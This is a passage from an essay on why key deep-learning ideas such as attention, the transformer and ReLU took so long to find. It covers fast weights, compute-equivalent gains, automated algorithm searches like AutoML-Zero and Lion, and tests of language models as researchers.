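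*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that kernel averaging measures similarity by geometric distance, while attention learns from the training data what should count as similar. This matters a great deal in translation, because nothing about the raw form of *homme* puts it near "man". Learning a measure of similarity takes a method for training hidden layers, which neural network researchers did not have in 1964. Statisticians also averaged final answers, whereas attention passes its average on to further layers. A reader of Nadaraya and Watson would have needed most of deep learning to get from kernel averaging to attention.

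### Fast weights in 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber came much closer. In 1991 he described a slow network, trained by gradient descent, that updates the weights of a fast network as a sequence comes in. For each item, the slow network produces a key $k$ and a value $v$ and adds their outer product to the fast network's weights. The outer product is a table of every entry of $k$ times every entry of $v$. The fast network then multiplies its weights by a query $q$.

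Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that this amounts to attention without the softmax:

$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

The left side scores each key and uses the scores directly as weights, while the right side builds the table first. In the earlier example, where each vector is its own key and value, the left side is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 4). On the right side, the three outer products sum to a table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and multiplying it by the query (2, 1) also gives (5, 4). Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the result, but anyone can check the algebra. The proof leaves out some details of the 1991 networks, such as an activation function applied to the table.

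Softmax lets the network single out one word by making the query larger. If the query triples to (6, 3), the weight on the best match rises from 0.665 to 0.950. Without softmax, the output triples to (15, 12), but each stored vector contributes the same share as before.

The table also has a fixed size. Keys with $d$ entries can point in at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so after more than $d$ items the memories start to interfere. Ordinary attention avoids this by keeping every vector, but it has to compare every word with every other, so a text ten times as long takes 100 times as many comparisons. Researchers have therefore returned to versions without the standard softmax, often called linear attention, for long texts.

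By 1993 Schmidhuber was writing about "internal spotlights of attention", so the similarity to modern attention goes beyond the formula. If fast weights count as the conception of attention, the delay was 23 years, from 1991 to 2014. But fast weights had no success in the 1990s comparable to the translation results, and Schmidhuber's group became known for the LSTM. The links between fast weights and attention that Schlag and colleagues cite date from 2016 and later, after attention had succeeded. A clever researcher could write down most of the operation in 1991, but this doesn't show that the field spent the next 23 years searching for the rest, since hardly anyone was trying to solve a problem that needed it.

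### Attention without recurrence

Bahdanau's system still had recurrent networks on both sides, linked by attention. It took until June 2017 for *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) to remove the recurrent networks. Its transformer uses no recurrence or convolution. In each layer, self-attention turns every word's vector into a query and uses it to take a weighted average over the vectors of the whole sentence. A small ReLU network then processes each word's vector separately. Skip connections go around both parts.

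Removing recurrence mattered because GPUs are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. A recurrent network can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 sequential steps. Self-attention handles all 50 words in one step. By the paper's count, it also needs less arithmetic when the sentence has fewer words than the vector representing each word has entries. With 50 words and 512 entries, self-attention takes about 1.3 million operations per layer and recurrence about 13 million. Uszkoreit (2017) called the design a much better fit for modern hardware in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog.

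The table compares single models on translation from English to German.

| Model | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system with attention, 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| A convolutional system with attention, 2017 | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| A recurrent system with many specialised subnetworks, 2017 | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

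The base transformer beat Google's earlier system with a seventh of the compute. The big transformer beat the best previous result, which came from several models combined, by 2 points. It also beat every earlier single model on English to French.

The design depended on some small fixes. The dot product of two random vectors with 64 entries, each of variance 1, has a standard deviation of 8. When scores are that far apart, softmax puts almost all the weight on one word, its slope is nearly zero, and learning stalls. Vaswani and colleagues therefore divide the scores by 8, the square root of 64. They cite an earlier comparison in which unscaled dot products did worse than Bahdanau's scoring network when the vectors were long, so someone who tried dot products without this division could easily have given up on them. Self-attention also ignores word order, so they add a pattern of numbers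 to each word's vector to mark its position.

### Is the transformer the slow idea?

Bahdanau wrote that he had not foreseen attention as the core operation of a network, but when he saw the transformer paper, he told his colleagues at once that recurrent networks were dead. He had gone nearly three years without coming up with the idea, yet recognised it immediately, as one would expect if the step was design-hard.

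Hardware doesn't explain the gap. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a K40, a graphics card released in 2013, sustains 3.7 trillion operations per second. One K40 could have trained the base transformer in about ten days, the same time Bahdanau's best model took on a similar card. Eight could have trained the big transformer in nine days, slightly less time than Google took to train its LSTM in 2014. The data was available too, since Vaswani's team trained on the same 2014 collection of translated text that the earlier groups drew from.

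The search itself would have been slower in 2014. If each run took ten days, a group with one card could test about 36 versions a year. The 2017 team trained a base model in 12 hours on one machine with eight newer cards, fast enough to test about 700 versions a year. "Attention Is All You Need" credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants", so fast trials clearly helped.

Several parts were also missing in 2014. Residual networks came out in December 2015, and layer normalization, which controls the size of each word's vector, in 2016. But much of the transformer's design existed by March 2015, when Sukhbaatar and colleagues stacked layers that scored keys by dot product, applied a softmax, averaged separate values and added the result to the layer's input. They also marked the positions of words. However, their network updated only the question's vector from layer to layer,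 not the vectors of the stored sentences. Using every stored vector as a query too would have brought them close to that design 27 months before the transformer was published.

People knew by then that recurrence was a problem. Cho remembers his group getting stuck on it before they had attention, and by 2017 researchers had tried to avoid it with convolutions in at least three other designs. In 2016, one group used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

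So the transformer is a better candidate for a slow insight than attention itself, because the problem was known, the hardware was sufficient and capable people came close without finding it. But the wait was short, at 33 months after Bahdanau's paper and only 18 after residual networks. If the idea would have taken 20 years to find on average at the rate the field was then searching, the chance of finding it within 33 months would have been about 13%, which is low but far from impossible. With an average wait of three years, the chance would have been 60%.

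## Would the late ideas have helped on the computers of their day?

The first transformers beat recurrent networks on the graphics cards of 2017, but on a 1989 workstation a transformer might have done worse than a recurrent network. Some ideas help by the same factor on any computer, while others are worthless on a slow computer and very valuable on a fast one. If an idea would not have helped in 1989, its absence then is not evidence that it was hard to find or that researchers neglected it.

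### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs $C$ FLOP for some result and a new one needs $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$, which can vary with the amount of compute.

Suppose an old method's error rate halves with every 100-fold increase in compute, a new method's error rate halves with every tenfold increase, and both have an error rate of 40% at 10¹² FLOP.

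| Compute $C$ (FLOP) | Old method's error | Compute the new method needs to match it | Gain $f(C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 80% | 10¹¹ | 0.1 |
| 10¹² | 40% | 10¹² | 1 |
| 10¹⁴ | 20% | 10¹³ | 10 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10% | 10¹⁴ | 100 |

A researcher with 10¹⁰ FLOP would find that the new method needed ten times as much compute as the old one, and a researcher with 10¹² FLOP would see no difference. An idea like this is scale-dependent. If the new method instead needed a third of the old method's compute at every scale, $f(C)$ would always be 3, and a small experiment would show its full value.

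### A 22,000-fold gain that nobody had observed

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts performance from the number of weights, the amount of training text and the year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance as much as using 22,000 times as much compute would have. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large in their data, and they warned that recent innovations might help much smaller models little or not at all.

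The formula also assumes that everyone in a given year uses equally good methods. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that controlled experiments show a larger benefit from extra data than the formula implies. If the formula underestimates that benefit, it overstates the rate of progress in methods, by a factor of about nine in Whitfill's first estimate.

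In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

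| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Activation function: from GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Marking word positions: from fixed waves to rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization: from after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Schedule for shrinking the step size | under 1.05 |
| Optimizer: from plain gradient descent with momentum to AdamW | 1.67 |

These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues undid the changes in activation function, position marking, normalization and schedule together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the separate losses would give 3.55-fold. They compare undoing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may do worse there than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much better modern engines are.

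All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### The transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. At their ratio of 40 tokens per weight, the largest runs took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the transformer and 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. They fitted a curve to each family's best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

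$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. To find the gain, we ask how much compute $C'$ a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with $C$. Setting the two losses equal gives $C' \approx 4{,}200\,C^{0.72}$, so

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'} \approx \frac{C^{0.28}}{4{,}200}$$

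The gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues report a 7.9-fold gain where the loss is 3.4 above the minimum and a 29-fold gain where it is 2.5 above. By the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the lower loss, several times the compute of its largest run, so the 29-fold figure is partly extrapolated. A "retro" transformer without the four later changes had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so those changes help by nearly the same factor at every size tested.

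They found one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 rule put most of any increase in compute into model size, so 100 times the compute meant a model 29 times larger but only 3.5 times as much text. Work on DeepMind's Chinchilla model in 2022 found that, for the same increase, both should grow about tenfold. The two rules give similar results at moderate scales, but the older one does worse at large scales.

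Gundlach and colleagues put a leading model's budget in 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, the curves show a 352-fold gain from the transformer and a 3.7-fold gain from the better division of compute. The other changes contribute 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the logarithm of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from computer chips over ten years.

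The total of 3,360 is very uncertain, because the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of 2023 compute budgets and the result depends on the small difference between the exponents 0.093 and 0.067. If that difference is a quarter smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, objects that the pattern might change at larger scales. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout the range from 485 to 35,860, so that finding is more secure than the total.

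The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. It had a single layer, and the program cut off its error signal after 32 tokens, although each passage had 128. A two-layer LSTM did worse, so the single layer was a reasonable choice at these sizes. But developers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on enlarging LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, though longer passages would probably widen it, because attention gives the transformer direct access to any earlier word.

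Two replies from 2026 would change the accounting. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that networks that use only some of their weights for each token are scale-dependent too. Gundlach and colleagues count this technique as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold at large scales. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, the newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain and the newer text gave 12-fold. Better text could therefore explain much of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

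### Changes that hurt small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested individual changes on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model. They sorted the changes beforehand into compute-independent ones, which should help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which should help mainly at large scales. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the same loss.

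| Change | Expected type | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing the same keys and values across several sets of queries, and sparse attention processes each word using only some of the earlier words. Both made the smaller model learn less efficiently, but the larger model learned almost as efficiently with them as without them. Someone who tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would have needed about twice as much compute for the same result, and would probably have dropped it.

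The changes don't divide cleanly into two types, though. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent changes fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model doubled in size. The scale-dependent changes never helped in these experiments, so the evidence that they help at larger scales comes from other work. The experiments also compared only two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

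### How far back is 1989?

The workstation that trained LeCun's digit reader ran at 16.67 million cycles per second, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*. Even at one operation per cycle, it would have performed only 4 × 10¹² FLOP in three days of training. The network processed about 168,000 digits during training, at roughly 380,000 operations each, so the useful arithmetic came to only about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

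The fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, more than 150,000 times the digit reader's compute. Extending them back to 1989 means crossing five orders of magnitude, about as many as extending them forward to 2023. Taken literally, the extended curves meet at about 10¹³ FLOP, which would have taken the workstation more than a year. Below that the LSTM is more efficient, and at the digit reader's scale the transformer needs about four times as much compute to match it.

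The curves can't be taken literally that far down, because in three days the workstation could have trained the smallest of these language models on only about 7,000 tokens, fewer than there are in the vocabulary. Neither network would have learned anything worth comparing. Sanderson's smaller model would have taken 20 minutes to train on a single token. A researcher in 1989 would have chosen a much smaller network and an easier task, and we can learn very little about that case from these experiments.

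Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes how a hobbyist named Damien trained a very small transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer of the 1970s. The project's page, *ATTN/11*, reports that training took 350 steps and 5.5 minutes. The program stored fractions as whole numbers and kept more precision in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Evidently a computer of that period could carry out every operation a small transformer needs. But the task was a toy, and we can't tell from one successful run whether a recurrent network would have done it with less computation.

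### Which delays does scale explain?

Scale explains well why nobody adopted something like the transformer in the 1990s. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, its gain over the LSTM is about sevenfold, but a run of that size would have taken the 1989 workstation almost 1,300 years. If the same money bought 100 times as much computing power every decade, the run would have taken about 13 years in 1999 and six or seven weeks in 2009. Until the late 2000s, a researcher with one machine could hardly have discovered that the transformer was better, even with the complete design.

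The explanation fails for the last few years before 2017, because by 2014 the transformer would have been far better than its rivals on the computers people were already using. AlexNet took 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012, and the transformer's gain on the curves at that scale is about 20-fold. Bahdanau's best translation model took roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ in 2014, where the gain is about 36-fold. These figures come from predicting text, not translation, but Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20- to 50-fold from the translation results of 2017.

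A shortage of compute explains the delay even less well when a fix helps equally at every scale, because a small experiment would have revealed the benefit. But the benefit may have been so small that researchers missed it or didn't bother to switch. By the transformer curve, SwiGLU's 1.17-fold gain lowers the loss from 5.30 to about 5.25, a difference that a slightly wrong step size could easily hide. Even a twofold gain lowers the loss only to 5.09.

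It is harder to judge whether ReLU, max(0, x), would have helped, because none of these experiments compared it with the sigmoid. GeLU and SwiGLU are both later variants of ReLU. Every transformer tested also had skip connections and sensible starting weights, so the results don't show how much those helped.

Fixes of this kind also overlap. Normalization already prevents many of the problems that ReLU once solved, so replacing ReLU with a sigmoid in a modern network could make ReLU look less useful than it was. The gain from a fix may not even be finite. Ioffe and Szegedy's deep sigmoid network learned nothing without normalization, and if more training would not have helped, no amount of compute could make up for the missing fix.

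ReLU and skip connections were valuable mainly in deep networks, which took more compute to train than shallow ones. Patel and Han suggest that improvements to model design have mattered mainly because they keep larger models from failing during training. An experiment that tests only small models will miss most of that value.

The size of a gain also depends on the method it replaces. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all of the same modern design. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against a standard transformer. For a researcher in 1989, who had neither, the relevant comparison would have been a simpler recurrent network or a hand-built system, and these experiments don't include either.

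Image recognition gives better evidence that late ideas would have helped earlier. Ho and colleagues cite work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the methods of 2019 could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. If computing power per euro grows 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, a 44-fold saving equals about five to eight years of growth. Someone who knew the methods of 2019 could therefore have matched AlexNet for the same money between about 2004 and 2007, given enough labelled photographs. But some of those methods, such as skip connections, solved problems that people met only after AlexNet.

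Johannes Fichte and colleagues ran a stricter test on another kind of software, SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Ho and colleagues recount that the two combinations solved a similar number of problems. In that field, the later ideas would clearly have been useful on the old machines.

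### How much compute does it take to find an improvement?

Finding an idea can take more compute than using it, because finding it takes many trials. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute behind 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, counting the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 12 times as much as training one base model.

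One 2013 graphics card could have done that much work in about four months, and eight could have done it in 16 days. Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed trials. If those took nine times as much compute as the published experiments, the whole search would have taken eight cards about five months, which a well-equipped group could have afforded in 2014.

Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2. Nine took almost none, several because they only reorganise a calculation without changing its result. Among the others, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold, so improvements may be getting more expensive to find.

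But researchers may use whatever compute they have. Developing RMSNorm, a simplified form of layer normalization, took more than three times as much compute as developing the transformer, although Gundlach and colleagues measured its gain at only 9%. The compute used to develop a published idea is therefore a poor guide to how much it needed. Barnett notes that researchers on a tighter budget would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones earlier.

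Researchers who can run only small experiments will discard some good ideas and waste effort on bad ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea might make small models worse and large ones better, so that researchers reject it before reaching the scale where it works. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

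Forethought argues that more compute makes a scale-dependent idea both more valuable and easier to recognise. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one. The same reasoning applies to the past. If a first attempt at a transformer were so badly tuned that it wasted 90% of its compute, it would look worse than an LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the full gain is sevenfold. At the scale of Bahdanau's model, where the full gain is 36-fold, it would look more than three times better.

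## How much search does a machine need to find the same ideas?

Researchers seldom publish their failed experiments, so nobody knows how many trials it took people to find ReLU or the transformer. But an automated search can log every trial. If blind trial and error can find an old idea, the number of trials roughly measures how hard that idea is to find.

### Learning algorithms from empty programs

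Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used a computer search to build whole learning algorithms from 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, taking a sine or picking the larger of two numbers. They left out derivatives, so the search had to construct any gradient it used.

Each candidate is a short program with three parts. Setup fills the memory with starting values, and Predict turns an example into an answer. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. To score a candidate, the computer runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new examples.

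The search begins with a population of empty programs, usually 100 to 1,000 on each processor core. In each cycle the computer deletes the oldest program, picks about ten others at random and copies the best of them. It then usually alters the copy by adding or deleting a line, changing a line's inputs or rewriting a whole part. As in evolution, these changes are random, and only the choice of which program to copy favours useful ones.

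In the main experiments, the programs had to distinguish two kinds of object in small photographs, each reduced to at most 256 numbers. Each search ran on 10,000 cores, and each core processed 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. At that pace, the cores together would process between 9 and 43 trillion programs in five days. Many were duplicates, which the computer detected and did not score again.

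In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting program beat a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. On full-size photographs, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the network. This program calculated a correct gradient and rescaled it to a fixed length, added noise to its input, and combined the weights from all its training steps. People already used all of these techniques. But the program had only one table of weights, so it did not need backpropagation through a hidden layer.

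Backpropagation emerged in a separate experiment, where small ReLU networks with random weights supplied the right answers. With a single task, the search copied that network's weights into the program. With 100 tasks, each with different weights, copying no longer worked, and the search found a program that learned the weights. That program used max(0, x) in Predict and a backward pass in Learn, with a slight approximation for the second layer. The search used 1,000 cores, so it could have tried at most about 4 trillion programs in five days, and probably tried far fewer because scoring took longer.

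Real and colleagues then started new searches from this network on changed tasks. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added random noise to the ReLU, a little like dropout, while none of 30 did so with 800 examples. When training time was short, all 30 searches found a way to shrink the step size as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 when it was longer. The searches found these remedies mainly when the task created a need for them, much as skip connections became standard soon after people tried to train networks of more than 20 layers.

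### Why evolution beat random search

To measure how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues also generated programs at random. On data that follow a simple linear rule, about one random program in 10 million did better than a standard hand-written method. Good programs for other simple tasks were as rare as one in a trillion. Evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on the linear data, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. Random search found no good programs on the data from neural networks.

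Evolution can do better than random search only if partly correct programs score higher than useless ones. Suppose a program has 12 lines and each has ten possible versions, one of them right. If the score improves only when all 12 lines are right, a search needs about a trillion trials. If each correct line improves the score, the search can fix one line at a time and needs about 120 trials. If the lines fall into groups of three and the score improves only when a whole group is right, it needs about 4,000.

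Hanson's locks are like the first case, so evolution would do no better than random search on them. It did much better in these experiments, which is evidence that search can find simple learning algorithms in stages, at least with the tasks and operations the team chose.

The search still needed a lot of computing power. In a simplified version, Real and colleagues counted how often a search beat a plain neural network. None of 100 searches succeeded with 10 processes, 10% succeeded with 100, and 53% succeeded with 1,000. The search method was just as important. Without four refinements, none of 30 searches with 1,000 processes succeeded. A group limited to 10 processes could easily have concluded that the approach did not work.

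### Starting close to the answer

Later searches, and one earlier search, began with much more of the solution in place. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for a replacement for ReLU by combining 25 functions of one number with 10 functions of two. The simplest candidates apply two one-number functions to a unit's sum and join the results with a two-number function, which gives 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 combinations. The computer could try all of these, training a small image network for 10,000 steps each time. Longer formulas gave about a trillion possibilities, so the team trained a second network to propose promising ones.

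The best function was Swish, $x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\beta$ is a constant or a learned number. It looks like ReLU with a rounded corner and a shallow dip below zero. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another.

Even 6,250 trials would have taken 51 years on the workstation that trained LeCun's 1989 digit reader, at three days per trial. In 2022, Karpathy's laptop could have finished them in a week, at 90 seconds per trial, although ReLU hardly helped the digit reader.

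*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a better transformer. It also used low-level operations, but 78% of random programs of a transformer's length broke down within five minutes of training, so it filled the starting population with copies of the transformer. After about 25,000 candidates, the search had found two useful changes, which were to square the output of ReLU and to blend each word's query, key and value with those of the words just before it. The search also made changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12.

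With 537 million weights, Primer needed 4.2 times less compute than the original design to reach the same performance. It needed about half as much compute as a transformer with improvements that people had already found, so a twofold saving is a fairer estimate of what the search added.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They used 45 mathematical functions. A program of nine lines, with ten variables and two inputs per line, can take roughly

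$$45^9 \times 10^{18} \approx 8 \times 10^{32}$$

forms. The team tried more than two million random programs, and the best was still much worse than AdamW, a standard optimizer. Searches that started from AdamW scored only 20,000 to 30,000 distinct programs each and found Lion, which blends the current gradient with a running average and uses only the sign of the result. Lion cut training compute up to fivefold on one large image collection, but on some large language datasets its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant.

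| Search | Starting point | Candidates | Computing used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Empty programs | 9–43 trillion, with duplicates | 10,000 cores for five days | 84.1% correct, up from 82.2% |
| Swish | A list of 35 functions | 6,250 in the simplest form | 10,000 training steps per candidate | Up to 0.9 points on ImageNet |
| Primer | The transformer | About 25,000 | About 27,500 chip-hours | About 2–4 times less compute |
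| Lion | AdamW | 20,000–30,000 per search | About 72,000 chip-hours in all | From nothing to 5 times less compute |

The last three searches mostly found new uses for formulas that people had already written down in some form, as happened with ReLU itself. Other researchers had proposed Swish with $\beta = 1$ for learning by trial and error, and powers of ReLU had appeared in earlier work on activation functions. Rprop had used only the gradient's sign in 1993. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based steps.

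People also had to decide which results to trust. Chen and colleagues searched on tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the tasks they cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger. At some point in a search, programs would keep improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, so the team had to retest the candidates at larger scales. The winning program contained needless steps and found the sign of a number by dividing it by the square root of its square, so people simplified the program into Lion.

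### What the designers already knew

The main objection to counting trials is that people who knew the answers designed the searches. For the backpropagation experiment, Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs. There were three for Predict and eight for Learn, compared with 58 for each in the main experiments. They also fixed the lengths of these parts at three and nine lines. The number of ways to choose the operations for those 12 lines was therefore

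$$3^3 \times 8^9 \approx 3.6 \times 10^9 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad 58^{12} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{21}$$

The shorter lists made the space 400 billion times smaller, before counting the smaller memory. If a blind search of the smaller space took one day, searching the larger one would take a billion years. Evolution is not blind search, so its search time would grow by less, but the trial count for backpropagation clearly leaves out much of the original difficulty.

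The short list also ruled out the on-off units that held researchers back in the 1960s, because Predict could use only two kinds of multiplication and a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The step function was available only in Learn, where it gives the slope of ReLU.

Ramachandran and colleagues also had max(x, 0) on their list of functions, so their search cannot show how hard ReLU was to find. Someone writing such a list in 1985 might have included only smooth curves.

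The number of programs a machine tries can also exaggerate an idea's difficulty. Someone who knows calculus can derive the backward pass on one page without trying trillions of programs. The count therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the difficulty for people. It is more useful for comparing similar searches to see how much depends on starting with the right parts.

### Language models as researchers

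Language models can use what they have read to choose their trials, so their searches are more like a person's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training text. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip. A model that needed 20 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40 would have a compute multiplier of 2.

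Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had an average multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. A search that would take AutoML-Zero trillions of candidates can therefore be very short when the searcher starts with the literature.

Part of the saving may come from predicting results, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models were about halfway between the accuracy of assuming that the last score would repeat and the limit set by random variation.

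But these experiments involved little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. If one experiment in 1,000 had such a component, there would still be a 12% chance of finding none among 2,140. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a published part.

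By these definitions, several of the late ideas would not have counted as inventions. A deep ReLU network combines published parts, and the transformer mostly does too. The absence of new components is therefore weak evidence that models would have missed these ideas.

Scoring is a bigger difference between TasteVal and the historical record. In TasteVal, the researcher learns after every experiment how well the result did on a clear measure, whereas in 1990 there was no measure that pointed towards very deep networks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

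Models also seem to be weaker at judging proposals before anyone has tested them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' and researchers' judgments of which of two AI safety proposals is better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who can misjudge good ideas, as they did when they rejected backpropagation for years.

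### Can a model find an idea it has never read about?

Asking a modern language model to invent ReLU proves little, because its training data already describes ReLU. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how easily memory can be mistaken for insight. A model with 20 billion weights had to identify which of two theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% when the researchers replaced them, which is no better than guessing.

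Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained each model to suppress its memory of a well-known computer science algorithm, then asked it to work the algorithm out again. The models failed on nearly half of the algorithms, and the ones they recovered tended to have simple structures or core ideas. Some memory may have survived the training, so their success rate is closer to an upper limit on their ability to reinvent the algorithms. Simpler ideas are apparently easier to reinvent, which is slight evidence against the view that ideas as short as max(0, x) are especially hard to find.

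Another way to keep the answer out is to train a model only on old text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 54 billion tokens of text, filtered to remove anything later than 1913. They used a list of 2,344 historical events to check for leaks of later knowledge. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-weight model trained on text from before 1931, which its makers call "contamination-free by construction". Given examples of Python code, this model could solve some simple programming problems. According to The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested testing whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could derive general relativity.

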